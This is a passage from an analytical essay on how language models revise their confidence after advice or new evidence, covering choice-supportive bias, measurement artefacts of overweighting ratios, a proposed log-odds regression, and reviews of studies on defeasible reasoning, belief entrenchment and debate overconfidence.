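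The planted answer often pushed the next one in the opposite direction. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, a planted "yes" made "yes" to the next question less likely in more than half of the question pairs. Some of these shifts make sense, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. When one Qwen model played a survey respondent, the planted answer pushed the next one in the same direction in 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when it played a helpful assistant.

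Armstrong did not credit any of the planted answers to another source, so the study cannot show whether ownership caused these effects. It does suggest caution about results from a single form of prompt, such as those from the latitude experiment.

### An older meaning of the term

Psychologists have long used "choice-supportive bias" for a different effect, in which people attribute better features to the option they chose. After choosing between two cars, for example, someone may remember the comfortable seats as belonging to the chosen car and the rattle as belonging to the other. In the latitude experiment, the term refers to the model's confidence that its answer is correct rather than to the qualities of the options.

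*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the older kind of bias. In its memory task, 17 models chose between two options in each of five pairs and then had to match each feature to its option. The descriptions were still in the prompt, so the models could have looked up every answer. Even so, most models assigned positive features more accurately when they belonged to the chosen option. The GPT models were also more likely to assign negative features to the chosen option, so they seemed to favour assigning it any feature. Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

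A second task did not depend on memory. A model picked one of two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and another model call then interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o rated these interpretations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The 284 people who did the same task were more biased than many of the models, with average scores of 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected.

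The researchers also changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". The average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one, so the gap grew from 3.9 points to 5.8. Ownership seems to strengthen this bias too. But two thirds of the gap was present when the prompt didn't say who had chosen, and some of it may be reasonable, since being chosen suggests that someone saw merit in the candidate.

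*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) proposes a remedy for the bias in this older sense. A model could learn to describe rejected options fairly and still become overconfident when it sees its own answer.

### When the two biases cancel

An ordinary chat leaves the model's earlier answer in view, so choice-supportive bias and the overreaction to opposing advice usually act together. The two nearly cancelled out in Gemma 3 12B. Its confidence after opposing advice was on average only 8.6 points too high when the answer was shown, but 30 points too low when it was hidden. Anyone who tested only ordinary conversations might conclude that Gemma handles disagreement fairly well.

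To separate the two effects, Kumaran and colleagues first found that seeing the answer raised confidence by about 21 points after neutral advice. They subtracted this boost from each change in confidence after opposing advice and compared the result with the ideal change. Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice its proper weight, with an overweighting ratio of 2.0.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees. Bayesian updating would lower its confidence by 16.8 points, to 63%. At a ratio of 2.0, the advice lowers it by twice that, 34 points, but seeing its own answer raises it by 21. Gemma ends at 67%, only four points too high, because the two errors mostly cancel.

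The other models show that this balance is partly luck (negative scores mean underconfidence):

| Model | Answers changed after opposition (hidden → shown) | Score after neutral advice (hidden → shown) | Score after opposition (hidden → shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | 0.001 → 0.210 | −0.300 → 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | −0.079 → 0.144 | −0.338 → 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | −0.154 → 0.136 | −0.312 → −0.250 |
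| o1-preview | 81.8% → 36.2% | – | – |

The larger Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right after opposing advice, while GPT-4o remained 25 points underconfident. After neutral advice, seeing its earlier answer raised GPT-4o's confidence by 29 points, more than in either Gemma model, and reduced its changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%. After opposing advice, seeing the answer raised its confidence by only 6 points. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reacts so strongly to opposing advice that seeing its earlier answer barely reduces the reaction.

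In Gemma 3 12B, the visible answer raised confidence by 39 points after opposing advice and by 21 after neutral advice. This complicates the ratio of 2.0, which assumes the same boost in both cases. Gemma may give opposing advice less weight when it can see its own answer. Or the visible answer may add a similar amount to the log-odds each time, which raises probability more when confidence starts lower. For example, adding 2.2 to the log-odds raises a confidence of 0.76 by 21 points and a confidence of 0.30 by 49. If the second explanation is right, the researchers subtracted too little and Gemma overweights opposition by more than a factor of two.

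### Predicting both biases on new questions

The statistical models that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers on SimpleQA, the four-option factual questions, allow a comparison of the two biases. There were four versions. Each adds up weighted predictors and passes the total through an S-shaped function that keeps the predicted confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers compared the versions by how well each predicted cases left out of the fit, and a higher score is better:

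| Version | Predictors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Initial confidence | 4,969 |
| B | A, plus advice | 8,905 |
| C | B, plus whether the first answer is visible | 14,614 |
| D | C, with separate weights for opposing and supporting advice | 17,263 |

The largest gain, 5,709 points, came from including whether Gemma could see its answer. Separate weights for opposing and supporting advice added another 2,649. (Version D's score is slightly lower in the main text, which reduces this gain to 2,422.) Both gains are more than ten times the standard error of the scores. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the predictors.

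Version D also closely predicted Gemma's responses to school mathematics problems. But the paper reports this test only for version D, so it does not show whether the separate weights improved those predictions.

The fitted weights with the answer hidden, 3.13 for opposing advice and 1.66 for supporting advice, also don't show how much more strongly Gemma responds to opposition, because the rescaled accuracies they multiply may not share a scale. The rescaled accuracy runs from 0 to 1 for supporting advice. The text gives the same range for opposing advice, but the printed formula runs from 0 to −3 and would make opposing advice raise confidence. The formula probably contains a misprint, and the two weights can't be compared without the correct version.

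Even on a common scale, supporting and opposing advice should not get equal weight on questions with four options. Suppose a model is 40% confident in its answer, considers the other three equally likely, and consults a 70% accurate adviser whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Agreement should raise its confidence to 0.82, and disagreement should lower it to 0.18. In log-odds, that is a rise of 1.95 and a fall of 1.10. Agreement is stronger evidence here because two sources that are both wrong will often pick different wrong answers.

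## How much of the asymmetry comes from the way it is measured?

In Gemma 3 12B, the overweighting ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. Part of that difference comes from the probability scale. A model that is 90% confident can lose 90 percentage points but gain only 10, so it has much more room to overreact when an adviser disagrees.

### The ceiling on each ratio

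The distance that confidence can still move, its headroom, limits how large each ratio can get. If a model's prior is 0.90 and a 70% accurate adviser agrees, confidence should rise by 5.5 points. Even a model that became completely certain would rise by only 10, so its ratio could not exceed 1.8. If the adviser disagrees, confidence should fall by 10.6 points but could fall by 90, which would give a ratio of 8.5. These are the limits for a prior of 0.90:

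| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal rise (points) | Highest supporting ratio | Ideal fall (points) | Highest opposing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 21 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 1.4 | 20.8 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 40.0 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

These limits follow from Bayes' rule alone, and Kumaran and colleagues do not report them. Averaged over the five advisers, the limit is 1.7 for support and 7.4 for opposition. At a prior of 0.80, which is closer to Gemma's average, the limits are 1.8 and 4.2. The supporting ratio could therefore rise much less above 1 than the opposing ratio could, which explains part of the difference between 1.095 and 2.58.

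The most confident answers can also distort an average of ratios. At a prior of 0.99, opposition from an adviser who is right 60% of the time should lower confidence by about half a percentage point. A model that abandoned its answer completely would therefore change its confidence by about 200 times the ideal amount, and a few such cases could raise the average a lot. This may be why dividing Gemma's average changes by the ideal averages gives a smaller contrast, roughly 2.1 against 1.4.

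The ratio is also undefined for the 50% adviser, whose advice should change nothing. If the researchers left those cases out, the figure of 2.58 does not reflect the cases where Gemma's error is easiest to establish.

### Equal overreaction can look unequal

Suppose a model gives both supporting and opposing advice twice its proper weight in log-odds. Its prior probability for its own answer is 0.80, and the adviser is 70% accurate. Supporting advice raises that probability to 0.956 instead of the Bayesian 0.903, a shift 1.5 times as large as it should be. Opposing advice lowers it to 0.424 instead of 0.632, a shift 2.2 times as large as it should be. Measured by these ratios, the model appears more sensitive to opposing advice, although it overweights both kinds equally in log-odds.

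To see whether this could explain Gemma's results, we can calculate the ratios for several imaginary updaters that all treat support and opposition alike. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, uses a prior of 0.80 and averages over advisers of 60% to 100% accuracy:

| Updater | Supporting ratio | Opposing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Double weight on all advice | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Advice weights implied by Gemma's switching points, full weight on the prior | 1.7 | 3.3 |
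| Half those advice weights, half weight on the prior | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, as measured | 1.095 | 2.58 |

Doubling the weight of all advice does not reproduce Gemma's results. A smaller multiplier, about 1.2, would bring the supporting ratio down to 1.1, but the opposing ratio would then be only about 1.2.

The next updater uses the advice weights implied by Gemma's switching points for the 50%, 60% and 70% advisers, extended in a straight line to 80% and 90%. If supporting advice had moved Gemma as much as these weights imply, its supporting ratio would have been about 1.7. The measured ratio was only 1.095, so headroom hides some of Gemma's response to support but does not account for the whole difference.

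The updater with half weight on its prior comes close to both measured ratios. Its switching points are the same as Gemma's, because halving both weights leaves the balance between prior and advice unchanged. After support, the advice raises its confidence while the lost half of the prior lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancel. After opposition, both effects lower its confidence. A model could therefore produce the measured ratios without any special sensitivity to contradiction, by reacting too strongly to every named answer and giving its own earlier belief too little weight.

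This is only a possibility, since the match depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.70, the same updater has ratios of 1.3 and 2.1, and with a prior of 0.90 it has ratios of 0.8 and 4.2. Gemma's actual ratios combine cases with many different priors.

The results for neutral advice also count against a simple version of this explanation. A model that always gave half weight to its prior would lose confidence when asked again without any advice, but Gemma's average confidence barely changed. The model would have to discount its prior only when an adviser names an answer, which is the situation in which Kawada and Kellis found models underweighting their initial preferences. Their models also discounted their initial preference less when the suggestion came in a user's sentence than when a tool returned the same value.

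Much of the apparent asymmetry in GPT-4o seems to come from being asked again. Its confidence was 15 points too low after neutral advice. Measured from that level, its score was 14 points higher after support and 16 points lower after opposition, which is nearly balanced. The same subtraction leaves a larger imbalance in Gemma 3 27B (11 points higher and 26 lower) and Gemma 3 12B (5 higher and 30 lower). Headroom still affects all these figures.

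### What hiding the answer implies

When the model's first answer is hidden, the prompt is the same whether the adviser's answer opposes or supports it, so any asymmetry in that condition can't come from the model seeing that the two answers disagree.

When a model is exactly undecided between a and b, it picks one at random. If an adviser then names a, whether the advice opposes or supports the model's answer depends on that random pick. When the answer is hidden from the model, its response to the advice must be the same on average in both cases, so any asymmetry must depend on how far the model leans towards one option.

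The asymmetry could depend on the model's leaning in two ways. The model might give a fixed amount of extra weight to advice that goes against its leaning. The gap between how far opposing and supporting advice move it, measured in log-odds, would then be the same whether its prior was 0.60 or 0.95. Alternatively, the model might discount its prior whenever an adviser names an answer, in which case the gap would grow with the prior. If the model gave its prior half weight, the gap would be 0.41 at a prior of 0.60, 1.39 at 0.80 and 2.94 at 0.95.

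The gap in log-odds between opposing and supporting advice would suggest a special response to contradiction only if it stayed the same whatever the prior. Kumaran and colleagues collected data that could test this, since Gemma answered every question with both opposing and supporting advice at each level of accuracy, but their paper does not report how the gap varies with the prior.

The paper includes two charts of Gemma's confidence in log-odds, but no overweighting ratio on that scale. One chart plots observed against ideal log-odds and leaves out 12% of the data because the values are extreme. Most of the missing data may come from the four of 36 conditions (11%) in which an infallible adviser named an answer, which makes the ideal log-odds infinite.

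### Errors that no change of scale removes

Gemma's response to the 50% adviser is an error on any scale, so it shows, without a ratio, that Gemma overweights opposing advice. It can't show an asymmetry, because supporting advice almost never made Gemma change its answer, which leaves no switching point for supporting advice to compare with the one for opposing advice.

The prompt said that the adviser had the same training data, so Gemma might have had reason to give disagreement more weight than agreement, even in log-odds. But overlapping mistakes cannot justify its switching points. When Gemma and the adviser disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. If Gemma is right on 80 of 100 such questions overall and the adviser on 70, Gemma is right in ten more of their disagreements than the adviser, however their mistakes overlap, so it should keep its answer.

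This argument may not hold if an adviser with 70% accuracy overall does much better on easy questions, which are likely to be the ones where Gemma is confident. If the adviser were right on 97% of the questions that Gemma answered with 0.96 confidence, switching to its answer would be sensible. But the prompt also gave the adviser's answer a 70% chance of being correct, which leaves little reason to assume a higher figure for a particular question. Also, an adviser with 50% accuracy overall could beat chance on easy questions only if it did worse than chance on hard ones.

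The use of a fictional adviser matters less for the asymmetry. If Gemma had discounted the adviser's stated accuracy, it should have updated less, but it updated too much. Any discounting also could not have depended on whether the advice was opposing, because the prompt did not include that information.

Reading confidence from token probabilities may also introduce error, but using stated confidence would be worse. Kumaran found that stated confidence is a poorer guide to correctness, and it can also cluster at the top of the scale. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time. Supporting advice cannot raise a confidence of 100, and its log-odds are infinite, so the asymmetry could not be measured from those answers.

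### Bad news and good news

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, the study introduced earlier, Zeng and Zhang tried to correct an asymmetry for headroom. They used intensive-care records to ask the model Qwen3-8B how likely a patient was to need a breathing machine within 24 hours. They then kept the patient's earlier measurements and the model's previous assessment fixed, and changed only the new evidence.

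The new evidence showed breathing getting worse or better by a matched amount. At the subtle level, the breathing rate changed by 4 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation by 2 percentage points and the flow of supplementary oxygen by 1 litre a minute. At the strong level, the changes were 14 breaths, 7 points and 4 litres. The researchers applied every version to 4,545 pairs of successive assessments:

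| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening (points) | Fall after improvement (points) | Difference (points) | Difference after headroom correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.43 | 11.66 | 4.78 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.86 | 18.72 | 12.14 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.21 | 25.55 | 19.65 | 0.158 |

The correction for headroom divides each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%, then subtracts one result from the other. With subtle evidence, the corrected asymmetry reversed slightly, so headroom can account for the original gap there. With moderate and strong evidence, the model still responded more to worsening.

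Unlike working in log-odds, dividing by headroom gives an ideal observer a score of zero only at a prior of 50%. For a patient at 20% risk and evidence that is 70% reliable, the ideal rise of 16.8 points is 0.21 of the available 80, while the ideal fall of 10.3 points is 0.52 of the available 20. The corrected asymmetry is therefore −0.31 at 20% risk, and it is +0.31 at 80% risk, even though the updating is perfect in both cases.

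For strong evidence, the corrected asymmetry was 0.324 among patients with the lowest prior estimates, and 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 in the three higher groups. An ideal observer would have a negative score at low risk, so the excess response to worsening there is probably larger than 0.324. If the highest group had estimates well above 50%, an ideal observer's score there would be positive, and 0.067 could mean that the model responded too strongly to improvement. We would expect a model that gives its prior too little weight to raise low estimates and lower high ones too easily.

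The good news may also have been weaker than the bad news it was matched with, because Zeng and Zhang kept all measurements within physiological limits. A patient with 97% oxygen saturation can lose 7 points but gain only 3, and someone breathing 18 times a minute cannot improve by taking 14 fewer breaths. This mismatch would be greatest at the strong level, where the measured asymmetry was also largest. Matching the evidence by likelihood ratio (how much more probable the measurements are in patients who will need the machine than in those who won't) would avoid this problem.

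The study compares bad news with good news rather than disagreement with agreement, because worsening evidence contradicts a low estimate of risk but agrees with a high one. Even a perfectly corrected result would therefore not answer the question about advice. The study does support the more general point that an asymmetry can remain after one correction for scale and still depend on which correction the researchers chose.

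### A regression that could separate the explanations

A better test would fit a regression in log-odds, with separate weights for the two directions of advice. Let w be the proper weight of the advice, log(a/(1 − a)) for an adviser of accuracy a. The regression would then estimate:

posterior log-odds after support = κ + α × prior log-odds + γ₁ + β₁w

posterior log-odds after opposition = κ + α × prior log-odds − γ₂ − β₂w

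Here α is the weight on the prior, and κ is any drift caused by asking again, which can be measured with neutral advice. The γ terms are the pull of a named answer regardless of its source's accuracy, such as Gemma's response to the 50% adviser. The β terms are the weight given to the stated accuracy. For an ideal observer, α and both βs are 1 and everything else is 0. If a model were especially sensitive to contradiction, γ₂ would be larger than γ₁, or β₂ larger than β₁, after the regression had accounted for α.

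The comparison between directions would not depend on the softmax temperature. A different temperature multiplies all log-odds by the same factor, so it changes the βs but not the ratio between them. Overweighting ratios on the probability scale can change with temperature.

The experiment would need two-option questions with a wide range of priors, and advisers who are less than 100% accurate. When the first answer is hidden, the researchers should classify advice by whether it names the option to which the model gives the higher probability. This is because the model sometimes samples the less likely option as its first answer, and advice against that answer then supports the more likely one. They should also estimate α separately for neutral advice, to see whether the model discounts its prior only when an adviser names an answer.

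Studies of people have used regressions of this kind for decades, usually without separating supporting from opposing advice. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a weight of 0.681 on the prior and 2.196 on the evidence. Someone with those weights who had a prior of 0.80 and an adviser who was right 70% of the time would have overweighting ratios of 1.4 for supporting advice and 3.1 for opposing advice, despite giving both kinds the same weight.

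Noise in the measured prior can make the estimate of α too small. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) addresses this problem in experiments where people report their priors. It uses the actual prior as an instrument, a second measure that helps separate real variation in beliefs from reporting errors. For a language model, researchers could measure the prior again with the options in reverse order and use the second measurement as the instrument.

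### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have run this regression on a language model using advice of stated accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues' regression on SimpleQA came closest, but it used the prior as a probability instead of log-odds, in addition to the problems with its rescaled accuracies and four-option questions.

The fitted weights are weak evidence that Gemma discounted its prior. With these weights, the equation predicts that neutral advice with the answer hidden would lower an initial confidence of 0.95 to 0.68 and raise one of 0.50 to 0.56. An ideal observer would leave both unchanged. But the researchers fitted a single weight on the prior to predict three different outcomes, so the equation may describe confidence poorly at the extremes.

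*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models not trained as assistants. The slope of observed against expected updates was below 1 in every model, so they updated too little overall, but the slope does not separate opposing from supporting evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracks changes in log-odds as scientific evidence accumulates, which removes the effect of headroom. It measures movement towards the true outcome, regardless of which way the model first leaned.

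*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgments, uses "asymmetry" in another sense, to mean the difference between how much probability a model's original answer loses and how much the suggested answer gains. All eight models showed this difference. With only two options, it would always be zero, since one option gains whatever the other loses.

A single weight on the prior may also be too simple. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that models can make the same prediction in two situations and then respond very differently to new evidence. In one case, no amount of evidence moved a rate that the model had been told. Under another question with the same Bayesian answer, the rate counted as much as 54 observations. When a fact has two options and the adviser is independent, Bayes' rule needs only the prior probability, so the same advice should shift two beliefs held at 0.80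 by the same amount. If it shifts a model's beliefs by different amounts, α will be an average over beliefs of varying firmness.

Bajaj and Tiganj's *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) has the most relevant data on log-odds. They gave models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models, and measured how far these answers shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds from their level without advice. On reading questions, nine experts who all gave the wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends.

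These shifts are large but not necessarily excessive. The prompts did not include anyone's accuracy, and nine independent experts who were each right 71% of the time would justify a shift of 7.97. The researchers also used the model's unscaled probabilities. If Llama needed the same temperature as Gemma, the calibrated shift would be only 2.4.

A second experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj gives a rough test of whether the direction of advice matters. They gave Llama opposite answers from a friend and another language model, and measured its shift towards the friend's answer. The shift was 0.09 when the friend was wrong and −2.48 when the friend was right. If only the source mattered, the shift would have been the same in both cases, so their conclusion that Llama gives less weight to friends than to language models can't fully explain the difference.

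The two figures are consistent with Llama giving a friend's answer 1.2 less weight than a language model's and also moving 1.3 away from the correct answer whenever the two sources conflict. The models answered nearly nine in ten of these questions correctly without advice, so the correct answer was usually Llama's own. Llama may have given extra weight to whichever source opposed it, or it may have discounted its prior once other answers were in the prompt. To tell which, we would need to know whether the 1.3 shift grows with Llama's initial confidence.

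## When do models resist contrary evidence instead?

Several studies have found the opposite of the advice experiment's result. Models kept a conclusion after the evidence contradicted it, or became more confident in it while an opponent argued the other side. The evidence in these studies was usually a fact, an argument or a disappointing result rather than another adviser's answer, and the models could see what they had said or done before.

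### Rules with exceptions

People often reason from general rules that have exceptions. If birds generally fly and Pip is a bird, it makes sense to conclude that Pip flies, and to drop that conclusion on learning that Pip is a penguin. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether language models drop such conclusions when they should.

Their program writes conversations about invented things with names such as Kitylu, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each conversation starts with some rules and facts and a question about whether a hypothesis holds. New facts then follow one at a time, each with the same question. The model answers only "yes", "no" or "unknown". A separate algorithm works out the correct answer at every step. The main test set contains 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

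There are two types of conversation. In default reasoning, a chain of rules leads from one property to the next, and a new fact can break a link. In inheritance reasoning, a thing takes on the properties of its category unless a new fact blocks them.

To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues looked at facts that arrived just after a model had answered yes. Some supported the hypothesis, so the model should have repeated its yes. Others defeated it, so the model should have changed to no. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case:

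| Model | Default, after support | Default, after opposition | Inheritance, after support | Inheritance, after opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 74.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 67.5 |
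| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 73.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 53.5 |

GPT-5.1 correctly changed from yes to no only 3.5% of the time in default reasoning. Of the 20 combinations of model and reasoning type, 19 could be tested for significance, and 17 of those showed a significant bias. The gap was less than a percentage point in one of the 17, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on default conversations.

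In default conversations, the researchers also asked whether each new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the opposing facts as weakening, yet it gave the right answer about the hypothesis after only 20.3% of them. When the researchers asked about the effect first, the gap grew in five of the six models tested. Gemma-4-MoE, which had shown no bias in default reasoning, now had a gap of 26 percentage points.

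### Could a preference for "yes" explain the result?

A model that answered yes to everything would score 100% after support and 0% after opposition. It would have the largest possible gap without resisting any evidence. GPT-5.1's scores of 97.0% and 3.5% are close to this pattern.

The two explanations predict different behavior when a model has answered no and then receives a supporting fact. A model with a preference for yes should switch readily, while a model that resists contrary evidence should stay at no. Sadhu and colleagues put these cases in a leftover category that they excluded from every analysis, so their results can't rule out a preference for yes. Asking whether the Kitylu *lacks* a property would also test this, because the correct revision would then be from no to yes.

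The study's other measure of bias has the same weakness. It is how often a model kept its first answer to the end although the correct answer had changed. GPT-5.1 did this 43% of the time in default reasoning. A model that always said yes would do it whenever the correct answer changed from yes to no, but never when it changed from no to yes, so its rate would be near 50% if both changes were about equally common.

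GPT-5.1 changed its answer to "no" after 71.2% of opposing facts in inheritance reasoning, so it doesn't say "yes" regardless of the evidence. But the inheritance prompt defined "no" to mean that something explicitly blocked the property for the thing in question, while the default prompt listed the three possible answers without defining them.

That omission matters when one step in a chain of inferences fails. Suppose titanium objects are generally magnetic and magnetic objects are generally heavy. If a titanium Kitylu turns out not to be magnetic, a careful reader might say its weight is unknown, since it could be heavy for another reason. The benchmark's answer is no, so "unknown" counts as a failure to revise.

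This may explain GPT-5-mini's results. It revised correctly 99.7% of the time when the prompt defined "no" and 20.3% when it didn't. In default reasoning, it kept an outdated first answer only 2% of the time, so it must usually have moved away from "yes". The explanation fits GPT-5.1 less well, because the paper reports frequent "unknown" answers only for the two Llama models. The intended meaning was also clear enough for Gemma-4-31B to revise correctly 90.7% of the time.

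Updating on an opposing fact is also harder than updating on a supporting one. A model can repeat its last answer after a supporting fact, but after an opposing one it has to trace the chain and find the break, and most of the models had to do this without writing out any steps. Letting Qwen3-32B reason first cut its gap in default conversations from 67 percentage points to less than one. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be a failure to work out what the new fact implies.

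Even if the bias is real, it doesn't contradict the advice experiment. Each opposing fact in *DERELAB* settles the question, so confidence in "yes" should fall to zero. A model can respond correctly or underreact, but it can't overreact.

Overreaction could show up only after facts that should not change the answer. In the easier conversations about branching hierarchies, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts. Yet across all inheritance conversations, it revised correctly after only 25.5% of the facts that defeated its answer.

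### Predicting the direction of an update

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures resistance without using the right answers. The method relies on the fact that an ideal observer's beliefs form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next belief (the posterior) equals the current belief (the prior). If a model's beliefs do the same, nobody can predict the direction of its next update from its current belief.

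The researchers write b for the probability a model gives to a statement and Δb for the change in that probability. They then fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. A slope of zero is consistent with Bayes' rule. If the slope is positive, statements to which the model assigns a high initial probability tend to gain more probability, or lose less, than statements with a low one. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

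The slope measures how changes in high beliefs differ from changes in low ones, so it doesn't by itself show that both move towards the extremes. With a slope of 0.10, the change in a belief of 0.80 is six percentage points higher than the change in a belief of 0.20. The higher belief might rise by three points while the lower one falls by three, or the higher might rise by six while the lower doesn't change.

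The score can be worked out for the kinds of updater discussed earlier. Take a model that gives some statements a probability of 0.80 and equally many a probability of 0.20, and let it consult an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time. From 0.80, the chances of agreement and disagreement are again 0.62 and 0.38. If the model responds to each kind of advice as Gemma 3 12B did on average, with overweighting ratios of 1.095 and 2.58, its expected posterior is

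0.62 × 0.913 + 0.38 × 0.366 = 0.705

Its belief therefore falls by 9.5 points on average from 0.80, and by symmetry rises by 9.5 points from 0.20. A line through these two changes has a slope of −0.32. The same calculation for other updaters gives:

| Updating rule | Expected posterior from 0.80 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.800 | 0 |
| Half weight on opposing advice only | 0.835 | +0.12 |
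| Half weight on all advice | 0.808 | +0.03 |
| Double weight on all advice | 0.754 | −0.15 |
| Double weight on opposing advice only | 0.721 | −0.26 |
| Half weight on the prior | 0.686 | −0.38 |

So overreaction to opposing advice should produce a negative slope, and resistance to it should produce a positive one. Reacting too little or too much to both opposing and supporting evidence also produces a slope, so the sign can't be used to tell whether a model treats the two differently.

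This regression would not work directly on the latitude data, because Kumaran and colleagues made disagreement as common as agreement, which would give even an ideal observer a slope of −0.11. An analyst would first need to weight the cases by how often each kind of advice should occur.

### What the Martingale Score found

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three tasks. The models forecast events, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views), and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. In some runs a model reasoned step by step, and in others two copies of it debated from opposite sides. The researchers also compared runs with no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, and one that told the model to argue only for its existing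 belief.

When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. The averages below come from the individual scores in the paper:

| Task | Reasoning alone | Debate between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 0.143 |

(For paper decisions, the paper itself gives an average of 0.086 for reasoning alone, which is the result if one ignores the minus signs.)

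These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long answer. The paper concludes that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages are consistent with this for forecasts and opinions but not for paper decisions. A debating turn also may not be comparable to a reasoning step. The prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference.

A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can also show a positive slope if its prior is too cautious. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.60 to answers that are right 80% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 70% of the time will agree with these answers more often than the model's prior implies, so Bayes' rule will raise its confidence to 0.631 on average. For answers it puts at 0.40 that are right 20% of the time, its confidence will fall to 0.369 on average. The resulting slope is 0.31, larger than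 any in the study.

Measuring belief raises a similar problem. He et al. had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning as an independent observer and state how probable the statement was after each step. If the first step only hints at a conclusion the model has already reached, GPT-4o's estimate will move further in that direction as later steps spell it out, even if the model's own belief hasn't changed. Other judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, which shows that they read the text in similar ways, but they could all be registering a shift in the text rather than in the model's belief.

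In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the measure detects a real fault in reasoning. But the experiments tested how models responded to their own reasoning, and the researchers left new outside evidence to future work. A model with a positive slope might therefore still overreact to advice, becoming more confident in its first guess as it reasons but abandoning that guess when another source disagrees.

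### Arguing for an assigned side

Debates do bring in outside arguments. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, held 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each model argued for a side it had not chosen, and after each of its three speeches it privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last:

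| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies whose estimates both could see | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50% in every round. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with estimates of 75% or higher. Detecting this overconfidence doesn't require deciding who won, which is helpful because the AI judges often disagreed with one another.

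The models' average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although it began too high and should have fallen towards 50% if they had learned anything useful from their opponents. For a single belief, that rise would be a gain of 0.61 in log-odds, about as much as an ideal observer gains when an adviser who is right 65% of the time agrees with it.

It is less clear that the models grew more confident because they resisted opposition. They wrote their opening speeches before seeing any of the opponent's arguments. Before each later estimate, a model saw the opponent's previous speeches and then wrote a new speech that the opponent had not yet answered, so at every estimate it had one more speech from its own side than from the other. The rise in confidence might come from the model's own latest speech, and the study had no condition in which models made three speeches without an opponent.

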